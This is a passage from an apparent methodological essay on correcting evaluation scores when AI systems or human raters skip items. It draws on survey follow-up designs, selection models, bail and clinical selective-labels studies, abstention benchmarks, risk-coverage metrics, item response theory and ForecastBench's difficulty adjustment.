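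Mai and Wu propose a method for choosing the excluded variables automatically. It searches for a set of features that predicts the known outcomes well and gives a value of ρ within a range the user sets. This could help when there are hundreds of features, but it can't establish an exclusion restriction. A good fit on the answered items doesn't show that a variable is unrelated to the missing scores. Mai and Wu cite a simulation in which ordinary regression on the biased data did better than Heckman models with an invalid excluded variable.

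#### When weighting makes things worse

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, July 2026) offers the most direct comparison with weighting. Howe trained small groups of neural networks to predict a number *y* from a single feature *x*. In the simulated data, the chance of observing an outcome depended on *x*, a random excluded variable and an unrecorded factor correlated with *y*. The training data included about half of the outcomes.

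Howe then checked the predictions for values of *x* where the chance of seeing an outcome was at most 30%. For ρ = 0.9, the table shows what share of outcomes fell inside intervals meant to contain 90% of them, and how far off the average prediction was. For scale, the random variation in *y* had a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Method | Excluded variable available | Outcomes inside the interval | Error in the average prediction |
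|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighting with the true probabilities | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman, two-step | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman, two-step | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman, both equations fitted together | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

Weighting did worse than no correction, even though Howe gave it the exact probabilities. It gives the most weight to outcomes that were unlikely to be seen, and these are the ones in which unrecorded factors played the largest part. The same could happen with skipped test items. If a system answers only 10% of one kind of question, the ones it answers may be the few it happened to know.

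The last row shows that good coverage can be misleading. Fitting both equations together without an excluded variable gave intervals that contained 84.7% of outcomes, but only because the intervals were very wide. The average prediction was still far off, and the method estimated ρ at 0.14 when the true value was 0.9.

The comparison favours the Heckman model because the simulated errors followed the bivariate normal distribution that it assumes. Howe also tested it on real data about house prices and wine quality, and the two-step version had the best-calibrated intervals in the regions with few outcomes, apart from a reference method trained on all the data. But Howe had simulated which outcomes were missing, again with a valid excluded variable. When ρ was zero, weighting was adequate and simpler. The results show that weighting can fail badly when unrecorded factors drive selection, but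 not that a Heckman correction would work in a real evaluation.

### How little evidence there is on skipped evaluation items

Howe's study also includes an example from AI evaluation. Researchers usually report a model's results on only some of the standard benchmarks, and may leave out those where it does poorly. Howe fitted Heckman models with no excluded variable to results collected by the website Papers with Code. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimate of ρ was at its limit of 1 or −1. The other estimates differed even in the direction of the bias. Howe presents this as a warning and suggests that conference page limits or the release dates of datasets might serve as excluded variables.

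That example concerns whole benchmarks that researchers didn't report, so it is weak evidence about individual questions that a system skipped. None of the studies described here uses a Heckman model to correct an AI system's score or a labelling project's results for skipped items and then checks the correction against the missing answers. The HIV studies are the closest parallel, but they rely on a laboratory test whose result doesn't depend on who asks for consent.

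The Heckman model may also fit poorly because it assumes two normally distributed errors with a single correlation. A system that skips whenever its confidence is below a cutoff may produce errors that don't fit this assumption at all. Safety refusals and skips due to uncertainty may even have error correlations of opposite sign, so an evaluator should at least model them separately.

Before using the Heckman model, an evaluator can test it on a benchmark where a forced-answer follow-up has already supplied the missing answers. The evaluator would hide those answers, apply the correction and compare the result with the full-answer accuracy. A correction that works for one system may still not work for another that skips items for different reasons.

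## Collecting data so that skipped items can be recovered

All the corrections so far start from data already collected. An evaluator who expects skips can plan for them by adding a little randomness during collection, which can replace assumptions that nobody could check afterwards.

| Design | Cost | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up a random part of the skipped items | Extra answers or expert judgements | Almost every followed-up item gets an answer, and asking again doesn't change it | Many items stay unanswered a second time |
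| Randomise pay or reminders | Bonuses and a large sample | Pay changes how much raters skip but not how they judge | Raters skip for several reasons, and pay affects only some of them |
| Assign items to raters at random and compare their skip rates | Little money, but many items per rater | Raters differ in how readily they skip, not in skill | Raters who skip less also judge worse |
| Override an automated system's decisions at random | Some worse decisions | The evaluator knows the chance of each override | Overrides are so rare that a few cases decide the result |

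Random follow-up should usually be the first choice because it gets answers for the skipped items themselves. With the second and third designs, researchers have to guess the answers for items that nobody judged.

### Following up a random part of the skipped items

Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a design for postal surveys in 1946 that follows up on missing replies. The surveyor lists everyone who hasn't replied by the deadline, picks some of them at random and sends people to interview them. The answers from these interviews then stand for all the missing ones.

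In the invented test, the evaluator might pick 60 of the 300 skipped questions at random and require an answer to each. If the system gets 23 right, or 38.3%, its estimated full-answer accuracy is

(566 + 0.383 × 300) / 1,000 = 68.1%

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2009), in *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator*, give the variance of this estimate:

V = (1/n − 1/N) × S² + (f − 1) × (N₂/N) × S₂² / n

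Here *n* is the number of questions in the test, *N* is the number in the pool they came from, and N₂ is the number in that pool that the system would skip. S² is the variance of the right-or-wrong results in the whole pool, and S₂² is the variance among the questions the system would skip. Each followed-up question represents *f* skipped questions, in this case 300 / 60 = 5.

If the evaluator cares only about these 1,000 questions, *n* equals *N* and the first term is zero. The second term is 4 × 0.3 × 0.240 / 1,000, which gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 64.8% to 71.4%. If the questions are a sample from a much larger pool, the standard error rises to 2.2 points.

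The worst-case bounds ran from 56.6% to 86.6%, so the 60 extra answers narrowed the range from 30 points to less than seven points. The new interval also excludes 74.0%, the difficulty-adjusted score. Following up 150 questions instead of 60 would halve the margin of error.

#### How many items to follow up

Asking a language model again is cheap, so an evaluator can often follow up every skip. Following up a random sample of skips is more useful when an expert has to judge them. Carlson (2015), in *Optimal Sampling Fractions for Two-Phase Sampling for Nonresponse in the Real World*, works through a survey of 2,000 people in which 500 respond by telephone, at $100 per interview. In-person interviews cost $500 each, and half of the people approached agree. Including the telephone interviews, the survey costs $425,000 if all 1,500 nonrespondents are approached and $175,000 if a random third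 are. Sampling is less precise, because its 750 telephone and in-person interviews are worth about 568 equally weighted ones, compared with 1,250 when everyone is approached.

If a failed first attempt costs nothing, the most efficient fraction to follow up is

√(cost of a first-round answer / cost of a follow-up answer)

If an expert costs 25 times as much per item as an ordinary rater, the evaluator should follow up one skipped item in five. Carlson shows that the same rule holds when some people also decline the follow-up. The rule assumes that the evaluator can also choose the size of the first round. If the set of items is fixed, it is simpler to choose an acceptable margin of error and follow up enough skips to reach it.

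#### When the follow-up is incomplete

Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that almost everyone would respond to the second attempt, as the survey history *Sample survey theory and methods* notes. This assumption is sometimes realistic. The US Census Bureau tried the design in 2000 and 2001 with letters, then telephone calls, then visits to a random sample of the remaining households, and reached a weighted response rate of 95.9%.

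*The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes two other surveys that did much worse, with only about 40% of the people followed up taking part. If 60% of the followed-up questions in the invented test stayed unanswered, the upper and lower limits on the true score would still be 18 points apart, before allowing for sampling error.

The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, shows why the second attempt is still worth making. After about ten weeks, interviewers randomly selected half of the 2,171 people who might still respond and pursued them for about ten more weeks. People interviewed in this second phase were more likely to have degrees, full-time jobs and high incomes than those interviewed in the first, so stopping after the first phase would have made the sample less representative.

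An evaluator should put more effort into following up a small random sample of the skipped items, for example by using the best raters and giving them more time, than into collecting whichever skipped items are easiest to recover. The easiest ones are probably those most like the items already answered.

Even a follow-up that covers every skipped item should include some answered items as a control, because forcing an answer can change it. When human raters skip some of a chatbot's replies, an expert's judgements of those replies help to estimate how good the chatbot is, but they don't show how accurate the original raters would have been.

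### Randomising pay or reminders

Evaluators can't always make raters judge the items they skipped, but they can encourage them with pay or reminders. The earlier essay example used a random reminder to fit a Heckman model. Random differences in pay or reminders can also reveal selection bias without a model.

For example, an evaluator might randomly assign a chatbot's replies to raters and randomly choose which raters get a bonus. Raters on ordinary pay might judge 70% of their replies and find 10% of those faulty, while raters with the bonus judge 80% and find 12% of those faulty. Both groups received replies of about the same quality, so if the fault rates differ by more than chance would explain and the bonus doesn't change how people judge, skipping affects the results.

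If the bonus only ever adds judgements, the evaluator can also estimate how often the added replies are faulty:

(0.80 × 12% − 0.70 × 10%) / (0.80 − 0.70) = 26%

The replies that raters judge only for a bonus are much worse than those they judge without one. But the remaining 20% are still unjudged, and it is risky to assume that they resemble the replies judged for a bonus.

#### A test against government records

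*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly that assumption can fail. In spring 2020, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults to an online survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. It randomly assigned each person a chance, from 0% to 10%, of receiving a card worth about $110 for finishing. Government records contained the earnings and employment of everyone invited, including those who never replied.

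| | No payment | 7% or 10% chance of the card |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 45.7% | 51.6% |
| Overstatement of average monthly earnings before the lockdown | 18% | 30% |
| Participants who said they had applied for unemployment benefits | 7.5% | 10.4% |

Paying people raised participation but made the bias worse. Those who took part only because of the higher payment had earned about $6,800 a month before the lockdown, compared with $3,700 for those who took part without payment and a true average of $3,096. The $6,800 is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about $1,700, because the higher payment persuaded few additional people to take part.

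Researchers could have detected the bias from the difference in benefit applications, without government records. That difference probably didn't come from careless answers, since 98% of participants' answers about benefits matched the records, and they matched about equally well at every level of payment.

Detecting the bias turned out to be much easier than correcting it. Dutz and colleagues tried several methods on the share of people employed before the lockdown, which was really 57%:

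| Method | Estimated share employed |
|---|---|
| Average of unpaid participants, uncorrected | 63% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Bounds using the random payments | 34% to 83% |
| Straight-line extrapolation | 77% |
| Heckman model | 83% |

The bounds were correct but wide. Both single estimates were further from the truth than the uncorrected average, even though the payments were random and the survey was well run.

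Dutz and colleagues think the methods failed because some nonparticipants saw the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others never saw it. Payment attracted people with high earnings, and a reminder email brought in people who earned somewhat less than the early participants. Extrapolating from the effect of payment alone assumes that everyone still missing is a busy high earner.

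They built a new model that included both kinds of nonparticipant, using the survey staff's judgement that about 40% of people never saw an invitation. With a straight-line assumption about the effect of payment, the model estimated average earnings after the lockdown at between $2,342 and $3,546, a range that includes the true $2,981. For earnings before the lockdown, it estimated $4,171 to $4,376. This was better than the older methods but further from the true $3,096 than the uncorrected average of unpaid participants.

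Raters may also skip items for different reasons. A bonus could persuade them to read long documents they had skipped to save time, but it wouldn't help them judge a translation from a language they can't read. If the translations are faulty and the long documents are not, the long documents will be a poor guide to the items still missing. An evaluator can get some warning of this by randomising two things separately, such as the bonus and the clarity of the instructions, and checking whether they lead raters to complete similar items.

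Randomising adds little expense when the project already pays bonuses. Dutz and colleagues reviewed articles in leading economics journals and found that 52% of the surveys researchers ran themselves offered some incentive, but only two papers varied it at random. The bigger difficulty is getting a large enough sample, because a bonus that changes few decisions to skip provides little information about the missing items. The evaluator should also include some items with known answers, to check that the bonus doesn't make people judge more carefully or more hastily.

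### Comparing raters who skip at different rates

Raters already differ in how much they skip. An evaluator can use those differences without paying anyone more, but must assign items at random. P. C. Mahalanobis, who created India's National Sample Survey, had developed a similar design by 1946. He gave interviewers random parts of a sample to measure how much the results depended on the interviewer.

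Suppose three raters each receive 1,000 randomly chosen replies from another chatbot:

| Rater | Skipped | Faulty, of judged replies | Faulty, of all replies offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 6% | 4.2% |
| Ben | 20% | 8% | 6.4% |
| Cleo | 10% | 10% | 9.0% |

The three batches should contain about the same share of faulty replies. Among judged replies, the faulty share rises by two percentage points each time the skip rate falls by ten. Extending this linear trend to a rater who skips nothing gives an estimate of 12% faulty replies.

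The 12% figure is right only if 30% of the replies that even Cleo skipped are faulty, and nobody judged those replies. If half of them were faulty, the true rate would be 14%, and her results alone are consistent with any rate from 9% to 19%. Even if the line is right, sampling error gives a 95% interval from about 9% to 15%. The method works best when some raters skip almost nothing, because the line then has to be extended only a short distance beyond the data.

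#### The source of the idea in bail decisions

The same problem arises when a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. If the judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed an offence or missed court. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017, because a human decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Their method for evaluating algorithms in this situation relies on cases where judges disagree.

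In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) needed the average risk of misconduct among all white defendants and among all Black defendants, including those whom judges had detained. Courts assign cases to bail judges almost at random, so the judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone, so the misconduct rates among their defendants are close to what they would be if nobody were detained. Extrapolating from these rates gives the average risk for each group. Cleo, in the labelling example, corresponds to the lenient judge.

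The approach doesn't work when all the decision-makers agree. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. Positivity fails again here, so comparing lenient and strict judges can't show what such defendants would do if released.

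De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating the experts' unanimous decision as the outcome. That can be reasonable for bail, where a judge who refuses release is usually predicting that the person is dangerous or will flee. It doesn't work for skips, because a rater who skips a reply hasn't predicted whether it is faulty. Replies that every rater skips need a separate follow-up, or bounds on how many are faulty if no follow-up is possible.

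#### When raters differ in skill

The straight line assumes that Ana, Ben and Cleo would reach the same verdict on any reply they all judged. Research on radiologists suggests that this is risky. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) studies how radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. An earlier abstract, Chan's *Selection with Skills*, reports that radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also had higher rates of missed cases among the patients they cleared. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often should have missed fewer cases.

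Chan and colleagues explain this by differences in skill. Missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, so it makes sense for a less skilled radiologist to diagnose it in more patients, but they still miss more cases. In their model, skill explains 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions. They warn that research that relies on how cases are assigned to decision-makers can be highly misleading if it ignores skill.

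In the labelling example, Cleo might skip so little because she works quickly and notices only 70% of the faults. She would then report 7% of her judged replies as faulty instead of 10%. The best straight line through 6%, 8% and 7% gives an estimate of 8%, instead of the 12% it would give if she had missed no faults.

One check is to compare faulty replies as a share of all replies offered, including skipped ones. If raters who skip less judge everything that the others would, and judge it equally well, this share can fall only by chance as skipping falls. With Cleo's mistakes, it goes from Ben's 6.4% to 6.3%. A drop this small proves nothing by itself, but the share should have risen if many of the extra replies were faulty.

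A better check is to give every rater the same replies with known answers and not let them skip any. The evaluator can then compare raters of similar skill or correct for their errors. Some of these replies should be difficult, since raters who agree on easy replies may still differ on the difficult ones that people skip.

### Adding randomness to an automated system's decisions

An automated system can also determine which outcomes anyone sees. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, studied models that predict blood test results. If a model is confident enough in its prediction, an alert suggests that the doctor not order the test.

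When an alert leads a doctor to skip a test, there is no result to show that the model's prediction was right. The tests that doctors still order have results that are harder to predict, so the model's measured performance falls even though the model hasn't changed. This bias runs in the opposite direction from usual because the missing cases are the easy ones.

Corbin and colleagues used Stanford hospital records to train models for three blood tests. They then simulated the alerts on 10,000 past orders for each test, hiding the results that an alert would have prevented. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen abnormal result than to a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC calculated from the visible results was up to 20% below its true value, an error large enough to make a hospital abandon a useful tool.

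Their solution is to withhold some alerts at random:

1. The model identifies an order that would normally trigger an alert.
2. The software withholds the alert with a fixed probability, such as 5%.
3. The doctor orders the test as usual, and the evaluator sees the result.
4. The evaluator gives that result a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20, and gives results that would never have triggered an alert a weight of 1.

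Corbin and colleagues exclude results from cases where a doctor ignored an alert. The doctor may have ignored it because of something about the patient that isn't in the records, so the right weight for those results is unknown. When alerts are withheld at random, the probability of withholding is known regardless of what the doctor can see.

In the simulations, the weighted estimates matched the true performance on average at every alert threshold and withholding rate. They became less precise as withholding became rarer. With 10,000 possible alerts, withholding 5% gives 500 results, each with a weight of 20, while withholding 1% gives 100, each with a weight of 100. The study didn't test the procedure in a working hospital, where staff might notice missing alerts and behave differently.

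Evaluators can similarly make a system that skips questions answer a random 10% of those it would have skipped. On the invented test, that would be about 30 questions, each representing ten that the system would have skipped. If the system got 11 of them right, its estimated full-answer accuracy would be (566 + 110) / 1,000, or 67.6%, with a margin of error of about five points.

The harm an override can do depends on who receives the result. Withholding an alert may lead to an unnecessary blood draw, while showing a patient an answer that the system would have withheld could do real harm. A developer can often avoid that harm by recording the answer instead of showing it. This works if someone can grade the answer later, as with a factual question, but not if the outcome exists only when someone acts. For example, a lender can't learn whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that it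 never made.

### What to log from the start

These designs depend on records that are easy to keep during an evaluation and often impossible to reconstruct later. The log should contain:

- **Every offered item**, including those with no answer, and the order in which they appeared. Without this list, the evaluator can't calculate coverage or draw a random follow-up sample.
- **The reason for each skip.** Raters can choose from a short list, such as "can't tell", "too long", "unclear instructions" and "don't want to view this". For an AI system, it is better to record the type of skip than to ask the model for its reason, which Ling and colleagues found unreliable.
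- **The time spent on each item**, including skipped ones. A rater who skips after two seconds probably hasn't read the item, while one who skips after two minutes has probably found it hard.
- **The rater's identity**, as a code that stays the same across jobs. For an AI system, the equivalent is the exact model version, prompt and settings.
- **Every random choice and its probability**, such as who received a bonus, which skips went to follow-up and when the software overrode a decision. If the withholding rate changes from 5% to 1% halfway through and nobody records it, the evaluator will give some results a weight of 20 when they should count 100 times.

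## Comparing AI systems that skip different items

When every AI system gets the same items, an evaluator can list which ones each system skipped and see how the others did on them. Economists who study wages have a harder problem, because they often don't know which job offers people turned down or what anyone else would have earned in the same job.

On the invented test, suppose the answer-all system correctly answered 535 of the 700 questions that the selective system attempted (76.4%) and 165 of the 300 that the selective system skipped (55.0%). The skipped questions were harder for the answer-all system, so they were probably harder for the selective system too. But these results don't show how many of them the selective system would have got right.

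### Comparing only the items that every system answered

The simplest comparison uses only the items that all the systems answered, so no system gets an easier test. On the 700 questions that both systems answered, the selective system leads by 80.9% to 76.4%.

The comparison is still unfair because the selective system picked those 700 questions partly by whether it could answer them correctly. The answer-all system could not skip questions on which it had low confidence. If both had answered every question, the answer-all system would have led by 70.0% to 68.0%.

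Comparing more systems also quickly reduces the number of hard items that all of them answered. If five systems each answer 90% of 600 easy questions and 40% of 400 hard ones, and skip independently, all five will have answered about 354 of the easy questions but only about 4 of the hard ones.

A cautious newcomer can even change the order of the systems already there. Suppose a third system also answers everything. It is better than the answer-all system on easy questions and worse on hard ones:

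| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All 1,000 | The 700 that the selective system answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-all system | 85.0% | 47.5% | 70.0% | 76.4% |
| Third system | 95.0% | 30.0% | 69.0% | 80.1% |

When the evaluator compares only the answer-all system and the third system, the answer-all system leads by a point. Adding the selective system shrinks the common set to 700 mostly easy questions, and the third system then leads the answer-all system by almost four points, even though neither system's answers have changed.

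If systems are compared in pairs, adding a third system does not change the result for the first two. But each pair then has its own set of questions, so the results can be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. A common-item score can show which system is more accurate on the questions they all answered. Reports of this score should include how many easy and hard items remain.

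### Accuracy at matched coverage

If a system gives a confidence score with each answer, the evaluator can sort its answers from most to least confident and compute the accuracy of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Plotting these figures gives an accuracy-coverage curve. For the answer-all system, it might include these points:

| Coverage | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 of 100 | 98.0% |
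| 40% | 376 of 400 | 94.0% |
| 70% | 609 of 700 | 87.0% |
| 100% | 700 of 1,000 | 70.0% |

The selective system answered 70% of the questions, so the fair comparison is with the answer-all system's 700 most confident answers. On those, the answer-all system is 87.0% accurate, compared with 80.9% for the selective system, although its accuracy on the full set was lower than the selective system's 80.9%. Each system is scored on its own selection of questions, so neither benefits from the other's selection.

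Matching coverage also removes the need to choose a penalty for errors. Both systems now give 700 answers, so the one with 43 more right answers also has 43 fewer wrong ones, and it scores higher whatever the penalty. This result applies only at 70% coverage, though, and the ranking could reverse at other levels if the two systems' curves cross.

A system that decides when to skip may give the evaluator only one point on the curve relating accuracy to the share of questions answered. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers and the second gives far more right ones, but these results don't show which is better at choosing what to skip, because the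 second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

### Trained skipping against a confidence cutoff

Developers can train a language model to skip questions, or they can leave the model unchanged and withhold answers whose confidence falls below a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches at matched coverage, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

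The table covers three training methods. R-Tuning teaches a model from examples to express uncertainty about questions beyond its knowledge. TruthRL and UCPO use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The confidence scores come from a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Each row gives error rates at the trained method's own coverage, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

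| Training method | Trained to skip | Cutoff on the original model | Trained for accuracy only, then cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The plain cutoff beat two of the three training methods but lost clearly to TruthRL. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate into parts:

error rate = (r₀ − (1 − c)G) / c − N

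Here *c* is coverage and r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *G* is the share of skipped questions that the original model got wrong. *N* is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. The invented selective system was not retrained, so *N* is zero, and its error rate is (0.32 − 0.3 × 0.62) / 0.7, or 19.1%.

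TruthRL was no better at choosing what to skip than a cutoff based on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. *G* averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the cutoff. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, with *N* averaging about 5 points.

That is why Zhang and colleagues also trained the models for accuracy alone and then applied a cutoff. Compared with three versions of TruthRL that had different rewards for skipping, this combination had an error rate 1.5 points lower on average and won 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points. On the other two models, the combination was 0.3 points worse. The evidence against TruthRL is therefore mixed, but a cutoff is more practical because a developer can move it. Changing TruthRL's reward for skipping moved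 its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine settings.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) also compared ways of skipping, using the open model Qwen3-14B. The baseline showed an answer only if the model's estimate of the chance that it was right, adjusted on separate questions, exceeded a threshold. The alternative was a separately trained selector that judged the same candidate answers. The thresholds were 65% and 85%.

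On 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. But these figures combine very different comparisons at two thresholds. At the 85% threshold, the baseline answered only two questions, while the selector answered 20.9% of all questions. At 65%, the comparison was nearly matched, with coverage of 40.2% for the baseline and about 40.9% for the selector. The error rate at that threshold fell from 23.0% to 16.2%, which is good evidence that the selector was better at choosing which questions to answer.

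The results were worse on NQ-Open, a second set of questions that the selector had not trained on. At the 65% threshold, the selector's error rate on the questions it answered was 45.7%, compared with 63.2% for the baseline. But it also answered fewer questions (14.7% compared with 21.2%), which could explain some of the improvement. Both were right on less than 65% of the questions they answered, so never answering would have scored better under the study's scoring rule. Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself to skip questions, in 12 reinforcement-learning runs, but the changes they tested gave no consistent gains.

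### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarise a whole risk-coverage curve as one number, usually the area under the curve (AURC), which averages the error rate over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average gives too much weight to confident errors. If a system's most confident answer is wrong and all its others are right, its error rate is 100% after one answer, 50% after two and 10% after ten. Among 1,000 answers ranked by confidence, an error in the first adds about 11 times as much to the average as an error in the 500th.

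A system can therefore win on AURC even if it is worse both at answering and at ranking its answers. Suppose two systems each answer 20 questions:

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from most to least confident | 1 wrong, 15 right, 4 wrong | 11 right, 6 wrong, 3 right |
| Accuracy | 75% | 70% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 80% | 79% |
| AURC | 0.206 | 0.117 |
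| AUGRC | 0.075 | 0.098 |

Q scores much better than P on AURC because of P's single confident error. Traub and colleagues propose using AUGRC instead, which divides the number of errors at each level of coverage by the total number of items rather than the number answered so far, then averages the result as the cutoff moves. An error in first place then counts about twice as much as one halfway down the list, and P scores better than Q.

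The same kind of reversal occurred on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One method had better accuracy and better ranking than another but scored worse on AURC because of a few confident errors. The photographs involved were ambiguous or mislabeled, so labeling mistakes can greatly affect AURC. Across 13 confidence methods and six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five datasets.

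Someone who will use only a system's most confident 5% of answers should compare systems at 5% coverage, because either area also includes coverage levels they will never use.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

A different approach uses all the answers and adjusts for how hard each item is. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who take overlapping tests, gives every system an ability and every item a difficulty. In its simplest form,

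P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. Software finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit the answers. A system that answered mostly hard items can then get a higher ability estimate than one with the same accuracy on easy items.

*An IRT forecasting model* applies item response theory to human forecasters, whose average scores otherwise depend on which events they choose to predict. *Evolving with Open Worlds*, a 2026 paper on AI forecasting systems, makes a simpler adjustment by subtracting the average error on each question from each system's error. This can mislead if only strong systems answer a question, because their low average error makes the question look easy. A model that estimates ability and difficulty together can account for which systems answered each question.

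These models usually leave skipped items out of the calculation. This assumes that skips are missing at random given ability and difficulty.

The selective system breaks this assumption. The simplest additive model treats each system's accuracy on an item as the system's own level plus an effect for the item. With only the selective and answer-all systems to compare, the model relies entirely on the 700 questions both answered. It applies the selective system's 4.4-point lead on those questions to the other 300 and estimates its full-answer accuracy at 74.4%, when the true figure is 68.0%. Adding more systems would improve the estimates of difficulty, but it wouldn't show which questions the selective system skipped because it didn't know the answer. The doubly robust comparison by Choe and colleagues has the same weakness if it adjusts only for difficulty. Requiring the selective system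 to answer a random sample of the questions it skipped would help more.

### How ForecastBench compares forecasts on different questions

Forecasting contests show how much a score can depend on which questions people answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

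*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p) should skip any question with a true probability between *p* and 1 − *p*. For example, someone with an average of 0.09 should answer only if the probability is below 10% or above 90%. If an event has a 30% chance, even a forecast of exactly 30% has an expected score of 0.21, which is worse than their average.

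ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Every two weeks it offers 500 yes-or-no questions, half from prediction platforms and half from data series such as share prices. Entrants have little freedom to choose which questions to answer. Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line* that a model must answer 95% of them to appear on the leaderboard, and that the benchmark fills in missing forecasts as 50%. The question sets differ mainly because entrants take part at different times. The superforecasters, for example, made their predictions in July 2024.

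The benchmark therefore adjusts each score for difficulty. The formula, given in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), is

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025) measure the difficulty of a platform question by the Brier score of the market's forecast. For questions from data series, they use an additive model to estimate difficulty and forecasting ability together.

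In Dominus's figures, for example, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 platform questions, and the market had 0.1003. The average difficulty of all platform questions was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is 0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596. Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown this score as an index, 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6.

The adjustment seems to help a great deal. According to Dominus, the institute's own simulations found a correlation of 0.91 between the adjusted ranking and the true one, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Subtracting the market's error is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, and Dominus found that it isn't. When the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two-thirds of a unit, so forecasters look better when they answer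 harder questions. But for the superforecasters, correcting for this changed the adjusted score by only 0.0006.

The index also depends on the date. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on platform questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The average difficulty had risen as more questions were resolved, so an index from April isn't comparable with one from August.

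Sometimes the forecasters being compared have answered no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters can be compared only through other models whose questions overlap with theirs, which makes the ranking less certain. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism of the human-AI comparison. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells human forecasts, but its criticism is sound.

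In July 2026, the best AI system, from Cassi AI, was close to the superforecasters overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41, meaning a gap at least this large would arise by chance 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't justify ranking the systems above or below the superforecasters, though they also don't prove that the two are equally good. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

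### Unanswered questions in school tests

Organisers of international school tests face the same choice about skips. Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier discuss the problem in *Reframing country rankings in educational assessments* (*Science*, 2021). According to Freie Universität Berlin's summary, they argue that the order of countries can change depending on which aspects of students' test-taking behaviour get the most weight.

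PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, counted every missing answer as wrong up to 2012, according to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*. Since 2015, it has counted a skipped question as wrong if the student answers a later one, but it treats unanswered questions at the end as if the student had never received them, so the new rule penalizes slow, careful students less.

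The rule matters because countries differ in how often their students skip questions. In the 2018 mathematics test, *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* found 3.9% of answers missing in Hong Kong, 5.8% in Canada, 12.4% in Italy and 18.8% in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Most of the missing answers were to questions that students had to answer in writing. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, 27.9% of written answers were missing, compared with 4.2% of multiple-choice answers.

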